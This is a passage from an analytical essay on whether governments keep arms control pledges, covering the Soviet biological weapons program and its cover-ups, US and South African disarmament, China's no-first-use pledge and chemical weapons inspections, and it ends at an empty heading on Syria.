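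In 1945 American forces captured two German intelligence officers who had collected what Soviet prisoners of war knew about germ weapons. Some of the information was wrong, but it named several institutes. The program's main open-air test site was Vozrozhdeniye, an island in the Aral Sea, and German files identified it as a test site. American aerial photographs from 1957 showed buildings and security there consistent with a military facility. A 1965 US intelligence report still did not identify the island as a biological test site, partly because the test grids there were small and did not look like American ones.

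Soviet officials also accused the United States of waging biological war, in a campaign that ran from 1949 into the 1980s. In 1977 two retired Soviet generals wrote in the American magazine *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the Pentagon had long been developing "genetic weapons". Zilinskas thinks the article reflects the argument that had persuaded the Soviet General Staff to build such weapons, though American readers had no particular reason to see it that way.

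None of these signs was strong evidence of an offensive program, because each was almost as likely under a Soviet government that kept its promise as under one that broke it. An honest government might also have had a guarded island for testing defenses, closed military institutes, a growing biotechnology industry and a habit of accusing Americans.

A better clue was that the Soviet Union did not announce the destruction of any biological weapons or show it to anyone. The CIA had estimated in 1969 that the Soviet military had some ability to retaliate with such weapons, but by 1975 the Soviet government was saying that it had none. If both were right, it must have destroyed its weapons in between, as the treaty required. The United States had destroyed its own in 1971 and 1972 and had let reporters watch. The lack of any visible Soviet destruction did not prove that the stocks still existed,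 since the CIA might have been wrong, but it was a good reason to ask questions before the treaty took effect.

In 1971 a weapons test on Vozrozhdeniye caused a smallpox outbreak in the port of Aralsk that killed several people. This was the most revealing event before 1979, but the Soviet government hid it from the West, and Western researchers published a detailed study of it only in 2002.

Western analysts also tended to think that a country with thousands of nuclear warheads would not bother with biological weapons. This assumption was reasonable until about 1970, since many Soviet generals had thought the same, but outsiders had no way of learning that it was out of date.

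### The anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, four years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, workers at a military compound in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) failed to replace a ventilation filter, and anthrax spores escaped over the city. At least 66 people died, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The Kremlin's problem with plague is nothing new* (2026).

Ten days after the accident, a district epidemiologist told local doctors that the victims had eaten contaminated meat. Officials moved the patients to a military hospital, ordered vaccinations for residents, kept families away from the funerals and laid new asphalt over parts of the compound. The meat story was a lie, but like Biopreparat's cover as a maker of medicines, it contained some truth. People do catch anthrax from infected animals, and the cloud had killed livestock on nearby farms.

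By March 1980 the US Defense Intelligence Agency had a report on the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, based on four Soviet sources. The most important was a physician who had spoken to colleagues treating the victims. The victims' symptoms did not fit anthrax caught from food or through a cut in the skin, and men who had been inside the military compound had died of inhaled anthrax. The US government publicly questioned the Soviet explanation, and in January 1984 it told Congress that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention.

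American officials were right about the violation, but they got some details wrong, which hurt their case. A 1986 Defense Intelligence Agency booklet attributed the release to an explosion rather than a missing filter, and estimated that it was about a hundred times larger than Smithson reports. Doug MacEachin, who ran arms control at the CIA, later said the government's estimates of the Soviet program "never had a whole lot of credibility" because they repeatedly went beyond the evidence.

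The Soviet government closed the production plant at Sverdlovsk and moved its work to Stepnogorsk. The Sverdlovsk accident had given outsiders their best evidence so far of the program, but with no inspectors and no agreed way to investigate, the government could wait until they stopped asking questions.

### A defector and the Politburo's papers

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. (Zilinskas dates this to March, but other accounts say October.) Pasechnik told the British that Biopreparat was a huge weapons organization that was developing genetically engineered germs. He was the first senior insider to defect, more than seventeen years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

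The events that followed in Moscow are better documented than any earlier ones because Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee staff member, kept his papers. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) summarizes eight of these documents. In December 1989 officials discussed Sverdlovsk and decided to keep blaming natural causes. On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that the accident was under investigation and exchanging some information with the United States.

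Five days later the defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that there had been no accident at the compound, and that an exchange would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said about never having had biological weapons. The next day a deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, withdrew the proposal and blamed its "unfortunate ambiguous wording". The episode shows why a false declaration can be hard to correct from within. Each denial had made telling the truth more damaging, so even officials who wanted a little more openness could not get it without exposing the earlier denials as false.

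The American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest on 14 May 1990. (Leitenberg dates it to March, but a Soviet deputy minister's notes on the meeting support May.) On 15 May Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent Gorbachev a selective account of the program. When James Baker, the US secretary of state, raised the matter with Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze on 17 May, Shevardnadze said he did not think it could be true but would check. Officials then drafted his formal answer, which he gave Baker on 1 August: "We have no biological weapons."

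Shevardnadze's statement may have been partly accurate. Leitenberg found that Politburo papers from November 1986 onward proposed destroying the stockpile while keeping the rest of the program, and that the destruction apparently began in late 1989. If it was complete by August 1990, the statement was literally true, but the laboratories and the plants that could refill the stockpile remained.

Accounts differ on how much Gorbachev knew, and when. Smithson, following Alibek, writes that he approved a five-year plan for new weapons and production plants in the winter of 1987. Hoffman finds his role before May 1990 unclear. Leitenberg is certain from the Politburo papers that Gorbachev knew the program existed and repeatedly denied it to President George H. W. Bush, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and Baker. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British officials pressed him or Shevardnadze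 as many as fifteen times to close it. From the day after the protest at the latest, Gorbachev could not have been merely repeating what he had been told when he denied the program.

While Gorbachev's government kept its biological weapons program, it was destroying missiles under the INF treaty as American inspectors watched. Observers who judged his sincerity by his conduct on missiles would have been badly wrong about biological weapons. The contrast fits the prediction that pledges are more informative when outsiders can see a breach, but there are other explanations. Gorbachev was losing control of eastern Europe and of his own economy, and he increasingly depended on hard-liners who wanted to keep the program.

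Gorbachev agreed to let Western experts visit some of the sites. Before they arrived, staff removed incriminating equipment and memorized cover stories. According to Smithson, a separate document from Gorbachev provided for weapons work to resume after the visits. The first visits, in January 1991, made the experts more suspicious, because they saw chambers for testing aerosols and explosions, and much heavier safety containment than the declared research needed.

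Washington and London kept the dispute mostly private, and Smithson judges that they never applied enough political or economic pressure to force the program to close. Iklé's question about what happens after detection applies here, because the chance of getting caught had risen sharply but the penalty stayed low enough for Soviet leaders to keep denying the program.

### Yeltsin's admission and the failed inspections

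When a Soviet team returned from visiting American sites in the winter of 1991–92, military leaders asked Alibek and other senior scientists for reports that would help persuade the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, to keep the program and hide it. Yeltsin instead acknowledged the violation in January 1992 and promised to end the work. Leitenberg says the United States forced him to admit it. In September the deputy foreign minister, Grigory Berdennikov, said the offensive program had run from 1946 until March 1992, but the work had started in 1928.

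An admission like Yeltsin's deserves much more weight than a denial. Governments have every reason to deny having a program whether or not they have one, but a government would be very unlikely to confess to a violation that never happened. Yeltsin's statement is therefore stronger evidence that the Soviet program existed than any defector's memoir.

Yeltsin's decree abolishing the Soviet biological weapons program was a weak promise. He seems to have thought that a decree would be enough to end the program, but the officials who had run it kept their jobs. In 1992, Russia's formal declaration to the other parties to the Biological Weapons Convention said that the Soviet work had never achieved anything of military significance. Russian diplomats went back to blaming the Sverdlovsk deaths on contaminated meat.

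In September 1992, after further defections, Russia signed a joint statement with the United States and Britain that promised access to its biological facilities, including military ones. British and American experts visited more Biopreparat sites in 1993 and 1994, bringing the total since 1991 to seven. But Russian negotiators stalled on access to the military institutes, and the talks ended in 1996. Visitors never saw those institutes, which would have been the most useful sites for judging whether the program was over.

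Western aid achieved more than the negotiations did. American and European governments paid to convert Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to civilian work, which gave them regular access to those sites. In Kazakhstan, an American program demolished the Stepnogorsk plant. Leitenberg is satisfied that the converted sites were doing legitimate work, but he does not know whether the three closed military institutes ever stopped weapons work.

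After Vladimir Putin came to power at the end of 1999, the Russian government again said that the Soviet Union had done only defensive research, which the BWC allows. The documents support the 1992 account instead. In 2012 Putin added to the doubts by listing "genetic" weapons among the systems that Russia should be ready to develop. Zilinskas and Leitenberg both consider it hard to imagine a genetic weapon that the BWC would permit, though Putin's remark appeared in a long newspaper essay on future technology and did not describe an actual program.

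### What Washington and Moscow say now

The US State Department (2025) states in its annual report on arms control compliance that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program". It says the Soviet program was "absorbed, not dismantled" by Russia, which can now make biological weapons and use them for a range of military purposes. It says only that Iran's activities "raise concerns".

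The published reasons do not fully support the conclusion. The report cites Russia's failure to prove that it dismantled the Soviet program, its closed military sites, and the ongoing renovation of a virology institute at Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, that once worked on weapons. All of this would also be true of a secretive government with a defensive program. The department may have better unpublished evidence, but without it outsiders have to decide how far to trust American intelligence, which was right about the Soviet violation in 1984 but badly wrong in 2002, when it said Iraq had an active biological program.

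Russia consistently reports "nothing new to declare" about defensive research in its annual Biological Weapons Convention forms. NTI's *Risky Business* describes satellite images of extensive new construction at Sergiyev Posad that looks like a high-security laboratory. The site's commander has called it the backbone of the country's biological defenses. If he is right, Russia has had something new to declare, and its forms would be misleading even if the work is entirely defensive.

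Russia denies having an offensive program and continues to accuse Ukraine and its allies. In June 2026 the general in charge of its chemical and biological defense troops said that newly declassified American documents supported Moscow's claims about US-funded laboratories in Ukraine, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). He pointed to a map of laboratories where scientists had studied dangerous pathogens, but public health laboratories do this too, so the map does not show that Ukraine was making weapons. In May, Russia's ambassador in Geneva had accused Germany of running a military biological program in Ukraine. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* adds that in 2026 Germany failed to submit its annual form for the first time in forty years. A missing form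 is weak evidence of a weapons program, whether the country is Germany or Russia.

Soviet lies about biological weapons were still damaging Russia's credibility in October 2026, when a 28-year-old researcher at an anti-plague institute in Irkutsk, Siberia, fell ill and died, reportedly after dropping a test tube of plague bacteria. Officials called it pneumonia of unknown cause, and the federal health agency said it had found no microbes connected with her work. Russia told the World Health Organization that there were no plague cases in the city, according to The Irish Times' *What do we know about death of anti-plague researcher in Siberia* (2026). *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague* (Knox, 2026) reported that the US government had formally asked Russia for more information.

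The death may have had nothing to do with weapons. Plague occurs naturally in Siberia, and Engelsberg Ideas finds no evidence that the Irkutsk institute ever took part in offensive work. But Smithson writes that the Soviet health ministry had some of its anti-plague institutes look for germs useful for weapons. Officials restricted information, and the innocent explanation for Sverdlovsk had turned out to be a cover story, so foreign governments had little reason to accept a natural explanation for the death without evidence.

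The Biological Weapons Convention still gives its members no inspectors to send. They spent 2025 drafting proposals to strengthen the treaty, but procedural disputes prevented them from adopting a final report, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

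## Pledges that states kept

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the same treaty, which had no inspections, and the United States kept to it with some exceptions. American officials had decided more than two years before signing that germ weapons were not worth having. Their papers are now public, so historians can compare what they announced with what they thought in private. Historians still cannot do this for the Soviet Union.

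### Why Washington gave up germ weapons

When Nixon took office in 1969, the United States had no agreed policy on chemical and biological weapons. Critics at home and abroad were attacking its use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and a nerve gas test in Utah the year before had killed thousands of sheep. The White House ordered the relevant departments to review the whole subject, and the National Security Council staff summarized the results for a meeting on 30 October.

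The staff wrote that lethal germ weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". Commanders could not predict the weapons' effects or confine them to a target. Disease takes time to appear, so a president might not know about an attack for days, and a germ attack in response would take days more to work. Germ weapons would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war. Biological agents also decay in storage, and replacing 16 tons of wheat rust, a crop disease, cost about $800,000 a year.

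Germ weapons were also cheap, and the staff thought virtually any industrial nation could make them. Scientists who advised the White House, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, saw this as a reason to stop. They thought a country with thousands of nuclear warheads gained little from another way of killing civilians, and poorer countries would learn from its research how to make germ weapons.

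The agencies considered four options: keeping every type of germ weapon, keeping only those meant to incapacitate, researching both attack and defense, and researching defense alone. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, backed researching defense alone. Only that option would have let Washington support the treaty Britain was proposing.

The same review led to a very different policy on chemical weapons. The United States held about 30,000 tons of chemical agent, and the Defense Department wanted to keep enough to retaliate. Nerve gas acts within minutes, so it is useful on a battlefield, and officials agreed that Soviet forces in Europe were better equipped for chemical war. Nixon promised not to use lethal chemical weapons first but kept the stockpile.

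This is good evidence that governments give up weapons they can do without. The same critics opposed both kinds of weapon, and the same officials reviewed them in the same months, so political pressure alone cannot explain the different results. The germ weapons had not failed technically, either. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, a review of a book on the American program, points out that Nixon ended the program just as 25 years of work had come to fruition.

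Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 and extended the pledge to toxins, the poisons that living things produce, in February 1970. Over the next three years the Army destroyed its stocks. Much of Fort Detrick in Maryland, the main research center, became cancer laboratories, and a production plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas became a center for testing toxic substances.

The conversion was slow, which may help explain why the Soviet health minister called his 1972 visit superficial. According to a reporter Zilinskas quotes, the Soviet party saw one building much as the Army had left it, because the work had hardly begun.

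### The exceptions

Nixon told the public that American biological research would be confined to defensive measures such as immunization and safety. The same day, he sent officials a secret order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), that also allowed research into the offensive aspects of germs where it was needed to work out a defense. An outsider who had only the public statement would have expected a narrower program than Nixon authorized.

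The clearest breach was a small stock of poisons held by the CIA. Since 1952 the agency had paid a special unit at Fort Detrick to develop poisons and devices for covert use. In 1975 its director, William Colby, told staff to report any past activity that might look questionable, and an officer mentioned the Fort Detrick work. People who knew the project believed the agency's poisons had been destroyed with the Army's stocks, but the CIA could find no record of their destruction. Searchers then found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom in a little-used storeroom.

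According to the Church Committee's hearing record, *Intelligence Activities* (1976), Colby told senators that only two or three CIA officers at a time had been cleared to know about the work. Senator Frank Church, the committee's chairman, said the agency had kept the poisons for five years after the president ordered their destruction. The exhibits included a February 1970 CIA draft memorandum about a "contingency plan" for the stockpile, so at least some officials had thought about keeping it.

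The United States kept its pledge in the sense that it did not retain the ability to wage biological war. The eleven grams of shellfish toxin it held could in principle kill thousands of people, one injection or capsule at a time, but no army could fight with them. Keeping any banned poison still broke the pledge, though, and for a few weeks in 1975 it probably also breached the treaty.

The projects that became public in 2001 are harder to judge. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) revealed secret research that copied the main steps a state or terrorist would take to build a germ arsenal. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from commercially available equipment and made harmless bacteria in it. It was also planning to reproduce a Russian strain of anthrax that might defeat the American vaccine. The CIA had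 built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb.

RFE/RL (2001) reported that the White House acknowledged the secret biological research and called it purely defensive. According to the Arms Control Association's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, the CIA feared that the Soviet bomb was for sale and built a model only after failing to buy one. The model had no fuse and could not have worked as a weapon.

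The bomb is the hardest of these projects to defend. The BWC's exception for protective work covers germs but not weapons or delivery equipment. American officials could answer that a bomb without a fuse is not designed for use. That is a fair reading, but the United States would be unlikely to accept it from Russia. If American spies had found a secret germ factory and a copy of an American bomb in Russia, the State Department would surely have listed both as evidence of a violation.

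The projects began under President Bill Clinton, and the Bush administration rejected the treaty's draft inspection protocol weeks before the newspaper story. A Pentagon spokeswoman denied that secrecy about the research had anything to do with the rejection, but she also said that the protocol would make it "very hard to do biodefense". Her objection to the protocol resembles Coe and Vaynman's explanation of why honest governments refuse inspectors.

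All these exceptions became public through American institutions, without the help of foreign inspectors. An officer told the director of the CIA, the director told Congress, and reporters found sources who were uneasy about the later projects. A Soviet official who worried about Biopreparat had no equivalent of the Senate or *The New York Times*, which may be why outsiders first heard a full account from a defector.

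### Telling Moscow that the pledge was false

From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research, hoping to mislead Soviet scientists. Leitenberg writes that after November 1969, while Nixon was trying to show that the United States had given up germ weapons, the FBI and the Army also used a double agent to send messages claiming that a covert offensive program continued.

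The National Security Council and the CIA did not learn of the operation until early 1971. Officials shut it down by the middle of that year, before the treaty opened for signature. In *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, notes on a talk by Leitenberg, Wellerstein (2012) points out that its effects were hard to undo because Soviet officers would have taken an admission that the earlier reports were false as another deception.

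Garthoff (2000), a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, argued in *Polyakov's Run* that the false reports may have mattered. He identified one of the channels as Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the United States.

Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history gave the idea some support. They wrote that the belief in a secret American program "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty.

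These statements could both be true. One is about how much anthrax the Soviet Union prepared to make, and the other is about whether it would have had an illegal program at all. Soviet planners could have been committed to cheating for their own reasons and still have made more anthrax because they thought the Americans were cheating too.

The dates don't settle whether the false American messages influenced the Soviet decision to cheat. The United States sent the messages from late 1969 to mid-1971, and Soviet leaders approved the expansion between 1969 and the end of 1971. Leitenberg notes that the Central Committee papers never mention the messages. But those papers date from 1986 to 1992, when officials had little reason to revisit a spy's report from 1970.

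Leitenberg's interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists are better evidence for his view, because the interviewees had good reason to blame the Americans for a program that embarrassed them. But probably none of them saw everything the General Staff saw in 1971, so some doubt remains.

Soviet suspicion also predated the deception. Zilinskas quotes Garthoff's account of a secret decree of August 1967, which reviewed evidence of a large American program and ordered Soviet preparations to match it. That evidence was correct at the time. An officer who had read such reports for years, and then received new ones from a trusted secret source, would have had good reason to discount a presidential speech.

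The American pledge met the theorists' standard for a costly signal because the Army burned and sterilized weapons it could not quickly replace. But theorists tend to assume that a government sends one message at a time. Here the secret report contradicted the public act, and intelligence services usually trust what a rival seems to be hiding more than what it does openly.

### South Africa's six bombs

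In the summer of 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert, and Moscow told Washington. In August President Jimmy Carter announced that South Africa, under Western pressure, had given assurances that it did not have nuclear explosives and did not intend to develop them. Two months later Prime Minister John Vorster told an American television interviewer that he was not aware of having promised Carter anything.

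The assurance was false. Vorster had approved work on nuclear explosives in 1974, and by 1989 South Africa had six finished bombs and parts for a seventh, each designed to hold about 55 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Vorster's government gave up nothing by giving the assurance. It had not joined the NPT, no inspectors visited its enrichment plant, and the assurance let it avoid a crisis with the few governments still friendly to it.

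F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and decided within months to scrap the bombs. South Africa had built them when Soviet-backed Cuban troops were fighting in Angola, and planned to reveal them in an emergency to frighten Western governments into helping. By 1989 the Cubans were leaving and the Cold War was ending, so the bombs were mostly an obstacle to ending the country's isolation. Some historians add that the white government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to the African National Congress, which was likely to win the first free election. De Klerk had obvious reasons to emphasize the first explanation, but both may be true.

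Technicians took the bombs apart and melted down the uranium, and South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991. It then gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material that included hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. It did not disclose that the uranium had come from bombs, and the treaty did not require it to. De Klerk told parliament about the bombs on 24 March 1993, after foreign officials had suspected for a year and a half that the list was incomplete.

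The inspectors had to establish that South Africa had not held back a bomb's worth of uranium, which is much harder than measuring what it had declared. They could start from the fact that an enrichment plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235:

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste + losses

Inspectors can calculate how much enriched uranium a plant produced if its records show how much natural uranium went in and they can measure the waste. This is difficult because the waste is bulky and contains very little uranium-235. If inspectors misjudge the uranium-235 content of 300 tons of waste by 0.02 percentage points, their estimate of the product will be off by 60 kilograms of uranium-235, more than a South African bomb contained.

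The IAEA's first calculation of South Africa's highly enriched uranium production did not match the amount the country had declared. Inspectors reviewed years of daily operating records, interviewed people who had run the enrichment plant, and concluded that it could have made about the declared amount. After de Klerk's speech, they traced the uranium through the dismantling records, visited weapons buildings, and watched workers make the Kalahari test shafts unusable. The government let them go anywhere they asked. In September 1993, the agency reported that it had found nothing to suggest that the inventory was incomplete or that any of the weapons program survived.

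That conclusion covers nuclear material, and other parts of South Africa's account are weaker. South Africa destroyed its bomb designs before it admitted having built bombs, so inspectors could not examine the technical history directly. De Klerk said that no other country had helped, but later evidence showed that Israel had supplied tritium, a gas that can raise a bomb's yield, in exchange for South African uranium.

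While De Klerk's technicians were dismantling South Africa's nuclear bombs, a secret military project was still working on germs and poisons for use against the government's opponents, although the country had belonged to the BWC since 1975. As with Gorbachev's missiles and germs, the government's conduct on the inspected weapon did not reliably predict what it did where there were no inspections.

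South Africa still has roughly 200 kilograms of highly enriched uranium under IAEA safeguards, by outside estimates, and has resisted American requests to give it up. It could probably build a bomb again sooner than most countries. But it has kept the pledge for more than thirty years, under governments that had no part in the weapons program.

### China's promise not to strike first

On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, under any circumstances. It has repeated the promise ever since. It has also pledged not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states that don't have them.

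China's no-first-use pledge, like the Geneva Protocol, limits the use of weapons but not how many a state builds. Many observers still took it to mean that the arsenal would be small, and for about fifty years it was. Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping both thought that a few weapons would deter an attack. At the turn of the century, China had only about twenty missiles that could reach the continental United States, and in peacetime it kept most warheads apart from their missiles. Poverty and slow engineering had also kept the arsenal small, so its size was never clear evidence of doctrine.

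The arsenal then grew quickly. SIPRI estimated that China had about 320 warheads in January 2020 and at least 600 in January 2025. In 2021 researchers studying commercial satellite images found three fields in China's northern deserts with roughly 300 new missile silos. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 of them. It put the stockpile in the low 600s through 2024. It said production had slowed but still expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The American and Russian military stockpiles are much larger, at about 3,700 and 4,300 warheads in January 2025 by SIPRI's estimate.

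China's defenders say its pledge not to strike first explains the growth of its arsenal, because a government that keeps such a pledge must have enough weapons left after an enemy has struck. If an attack destroyed 90% of twenty missiles, two would remain. The United States has 44 interceptors designed to stop long-range missiles. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, it could engage eleven, so it might hope to stop both. With 300 missiles and the same losses, China would have thirty left, and some would get through. More accurate American conventional weapons add to the worry because they might destroy missiles in silos without a nuclear attack. On this reading, China needs more weapons to achieve the same aim.

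Others think the growth reflects a change of purpose. A larger force could let China threaten the United States with escalation during a war over Taiwan, to try to keep American troops out. China has fielded an accurate medium-range missile, the DF-26, that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. It is also building radars and satellites that would let it launch its missiles after detecting an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. Launching on warning doesn't strictly break the pledge, but a false alarm could lead China to use nuclear weapons first by mistake. The Pentagon doubts that China would keep the pledge if a conventional attack threatened its nuclear forces or the survival of Communist Party rule.

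Much of the evidence fits both readings, since silos, warning satellites and more warheads would help a government that wants only to retaliate as well as one that wants to coerce. China's conduct on transparency counts somewhat against the retaliation-only reading. It stopped reporting its civilian plutonium to the IAEA after 2017, while building reactors that could make more, and it suspended arms control talks with Washington in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. A government that wanted others to believe its arsenal was only for retaliation would gain from being open about its plutonium, even if it hid its missiles' locations for fear of a first strike.

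China also says that it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level that national security requires. This is closer to a promise about building, but China decides what the minimum is and has never published a number. Two hundred warheads met that standard and a thousand could too, so the growth of China's arsenal cannot break the pledge, and nobody could have used the pledge to predict that growth.

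The pledge not to use nuclear weapons first is also hard to assess. China has kept it, but no state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, including those that refuse to make the pledge. The Soviet Union made the same pledge in 1982, when it had tens of thousands of warheads. East German military papers released after the Cold War showed that Warsaw Pact forces kept rehearsing early nuclear strikes, and Russia dropped the pledge in 1993. Outsiders have so far learned little from no-first-use pledges about the size of a state's arsenal or its plans for using it.

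### What the kept pledges share

The table sets these three pledges beside the Soviet one, using the conditions that theory suggests should matter.

| Pledge | What the government gave up | Who could check | Military value as leaders saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, biological weapons, 1969 | Stockpile and production plant | Reporters and visitors; no inspectors | Low |
| South Africa, nuclear weapons, 1991 | Six bombs and the plant that made their uranium | IAEA, with full access | Low once the war in Angola ended |
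| China, no first use, 1964 | Nothing that it had built | Nobody | Low for striking first, while China was far weaker |
| Soviet Union, biological weapons, 1972 | Nothing | Nobody | Low in the late 1960s, then high |

Low military value is the condition that best fits the kept pledges, and the strongest evidence for this is that the United States gave up germ weapons but kept nerve gas. Low military value was not enough on its own, because the Soviet generals who had doubted germ weapons changed their minds. By then, American officials had closed their production line and dispersed its staff, so anyone who wanted to revive the program would have had to start by asking Congress for the money.

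That supports the prediction that giving up something valuable makes a pledge more informative, since both governments that scrapped their weapons stopped making them and the one that scrapped nothing did not. But two cases can't show that scrapping the weapons caused the restraint, because a government that has lost interest in a weapon is also more likely to destroy it. Britain had already abandoned its own biological weapons when it proposed the treaty, so its promise gave up nothing it still wanted.

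Inspections affected whether others believed governments more than whether governments kept their word. The United States kept its renunciation of biological weapons without inspections, but the KGB could still tell Soviet scientists that the renunciation was false. South Africa's government had lied about its bombs in 1977, yet the IAEA vouched for its account within a few months of de Klerk's speech because inspectors could trace the uranium. Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 without witnesses, and almost nobody believed it had done so.

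How fully anyone could verify that a state had kept its pledge depended partly on the technology. The amount of highly enriched uranium a plant has made can be calculated, so South Africa's critics could test its claim against numbers. A few grams of toxin in a storeroom, or a germ factory assembled from commercial parts, cannot be checked this way. China's silos are easy to count by satellite, but the related pledge concerns a launch order that its leaders may never have to give.

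## Chemical weapons declarations checked by inspectors

Chemical weapons allow the best comparison of what governments declared with what they had. Inspectors have checked governments' weapons declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997, and eight states have declared stocks. Two of those governments, in Libya and Syria, later fell, and their successors showed inspectors what the old rulers had hidden.

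The earlier Geneva Protocol of 1925 was much narrower and banned only the use of poison gas. France, Italy, the Soviet Union, Germany and Britain had all ratified it by 1930, and all five later made or stored poison gas. Germany produced about 12,000 tons of tabun, the first nerve agent, during the Second World War but never used it on the battlefield. Italy broke the ban by spraying mustard gas on Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975 and also built a large stock, so knowing whether a state had ratified the protocol didn't help distinguish states that built chemical weapons from states that didn't.

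### Gorbachev's announcement and Novichok

In April 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev announced in Prague that the Soviet Union had stopped making chemical weapons, had none outside its borders and was building a plant to destroy its stocks. Later that year the Soviet government invited foreign diplomats to see munitions at Shikhany, a test site on the Volga, and said it had no more than 50,000 tons of agent.

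Gorbachev may have been right about mass production, but he did not mention research. Since the 1970s, chemists at GosNIIOKhT, a state institute in Moscow, had been developing a new family of nerve agents that became known as Novichok. They designed some of them as binary weapons, which soldiers would mix from two less poisonous ingredients shortly before use. An inspector can mistake such ingredients for farm chemicals. In May 1987, a month after the Prague speech, a leak in the laboratory poisoned one of the chemists, Andrei Zheleznyakov, who never recovered and died in 1992.

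Vil Mirzayanov, another chemist at the institute, ran the department that checked whether foreign spies could detect its work. In September 1992 he and a colleague, Lev Fedorov, wrote in the newspaper *Moscow News* that the institute had kept developing and testing a new nerve agent after Gorbachev's announcement. The security service arrested Mirzayanov the next month, and prosecutors charged him with revealing state secrets but dropped the case in 1994. The prosecution is good evidence that Mirzayanov was telling the truth, because a government has little reason to charge someone with revealing a secret that doesn't exist.

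The 1987 statement was partly a good predictor, since the Soviet Union and then Russia did give up the old stockpile. But it was wrong to infer from the speech that Moscow had lost interest in nerve agents, and observers had no way of learning about Novichok until an insider spoke out. Russia signed the CWC in January 1993, while prosecutors were still pursuing Mirzayanov.

### How inspectors check a declaration

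A government that joins the CWC has thirty days to declare its chemical weapons, every plant that has made them since 1946 and any laboratory built mainly to develop them. OPCW inspectors then visit the depots, count the munitions, take samples and seal the stores. Inspectors also watch the weapons being destroyed and check that what arrives at the destruction plant matches what left the depot.

Inspectors also visit civilian chemical plants, which could make weapons. They carry out about 240 of these inspections in a normal year, and about 5,000 sites are eligible. A typical site could therefore expect a visit about once every twenty years, though inspectors go more often to the few that handle the most dangerous chemicals.

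These inspections start from what the government has listed. Any other member that suspects an omission can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on that government's territory. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused government has no right to refuse, but it can shield sensitive equipment and take up to 108 hours to let the team into the site.

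Governments have had the power to request challenge inspections for almost thirty years, and none has ever done so. The likely reasons resemble those that Coe and Vaynman give for the rarity of arms control. An accuser might have to reveal how it learned of the site, and it would invite similar demands on its own bases. Four and a half days is also long enough to move a small stock, so inspectors might find nothing and appear to clear a guilty state. Because governments have never used the power, it probably does little to discourage them from hiding weapons.

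### What states declared and destroyed

| State | Declared (metric tons) | Destruction completed |
|---|---|---|
| Albania | 16 | 2007 |
| South Korea | Several hundred, by outside estimates | 2008 |
| India | About 1,040 | 2009 |
| Syria | About 1,300 | 2016 |
| Russia | About 40,000 | September 2017 |
| Libya | About 25 of mustard gas and 1,390 of ingredients | January 2018 |
| Iraq | Not measured; old munitions in damaged bunkers | 2018, by sealing them in concrete |
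| United States | About 27,800 | July 2023 |

Governments have declared a little over 72,000 tons of chemical weapons, about 94% of it held by Russia and the United States. South Korea has never publicly confirmed its stock, and the OPCW refers to the country only as "a state party". Its citizens and neighbors therefore learned less from its declaration than the inspectors did.

The treaty set a 2007 deadline for destroying declared stocks, which members could extend to 2012. Uzumcu (2024), who led the OPCW from 2010 to 2018, recalls that there was no legal basis for going beyond 2012 and that members argued, sometimes fiercely, before allowing the largest possessors to continue. Russia finished five years after 2012 and the United States eleven, so their promised dates were poor forecasts. But inspectors could see the stocks shrinking each year, so few governments took the delays as a sign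 that either country meant to keep its declared weapons.

India's case shows how a government's statements can change when someone will check them. In 1992 India and Pakistan promised each other never to develop, produce or otherwise acquire chemical weapons, but their agreement did not provide for inspections. In June 1997, weeks after the CWC took effect, India declared more than a thousand tons of mustard gas. It had either made the gas after the 1992 pledge or already had it and said nothing. India may have been ready to give up the weapons anyway, but it admitted to them only when inspectors were about to arrive.

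### Syria

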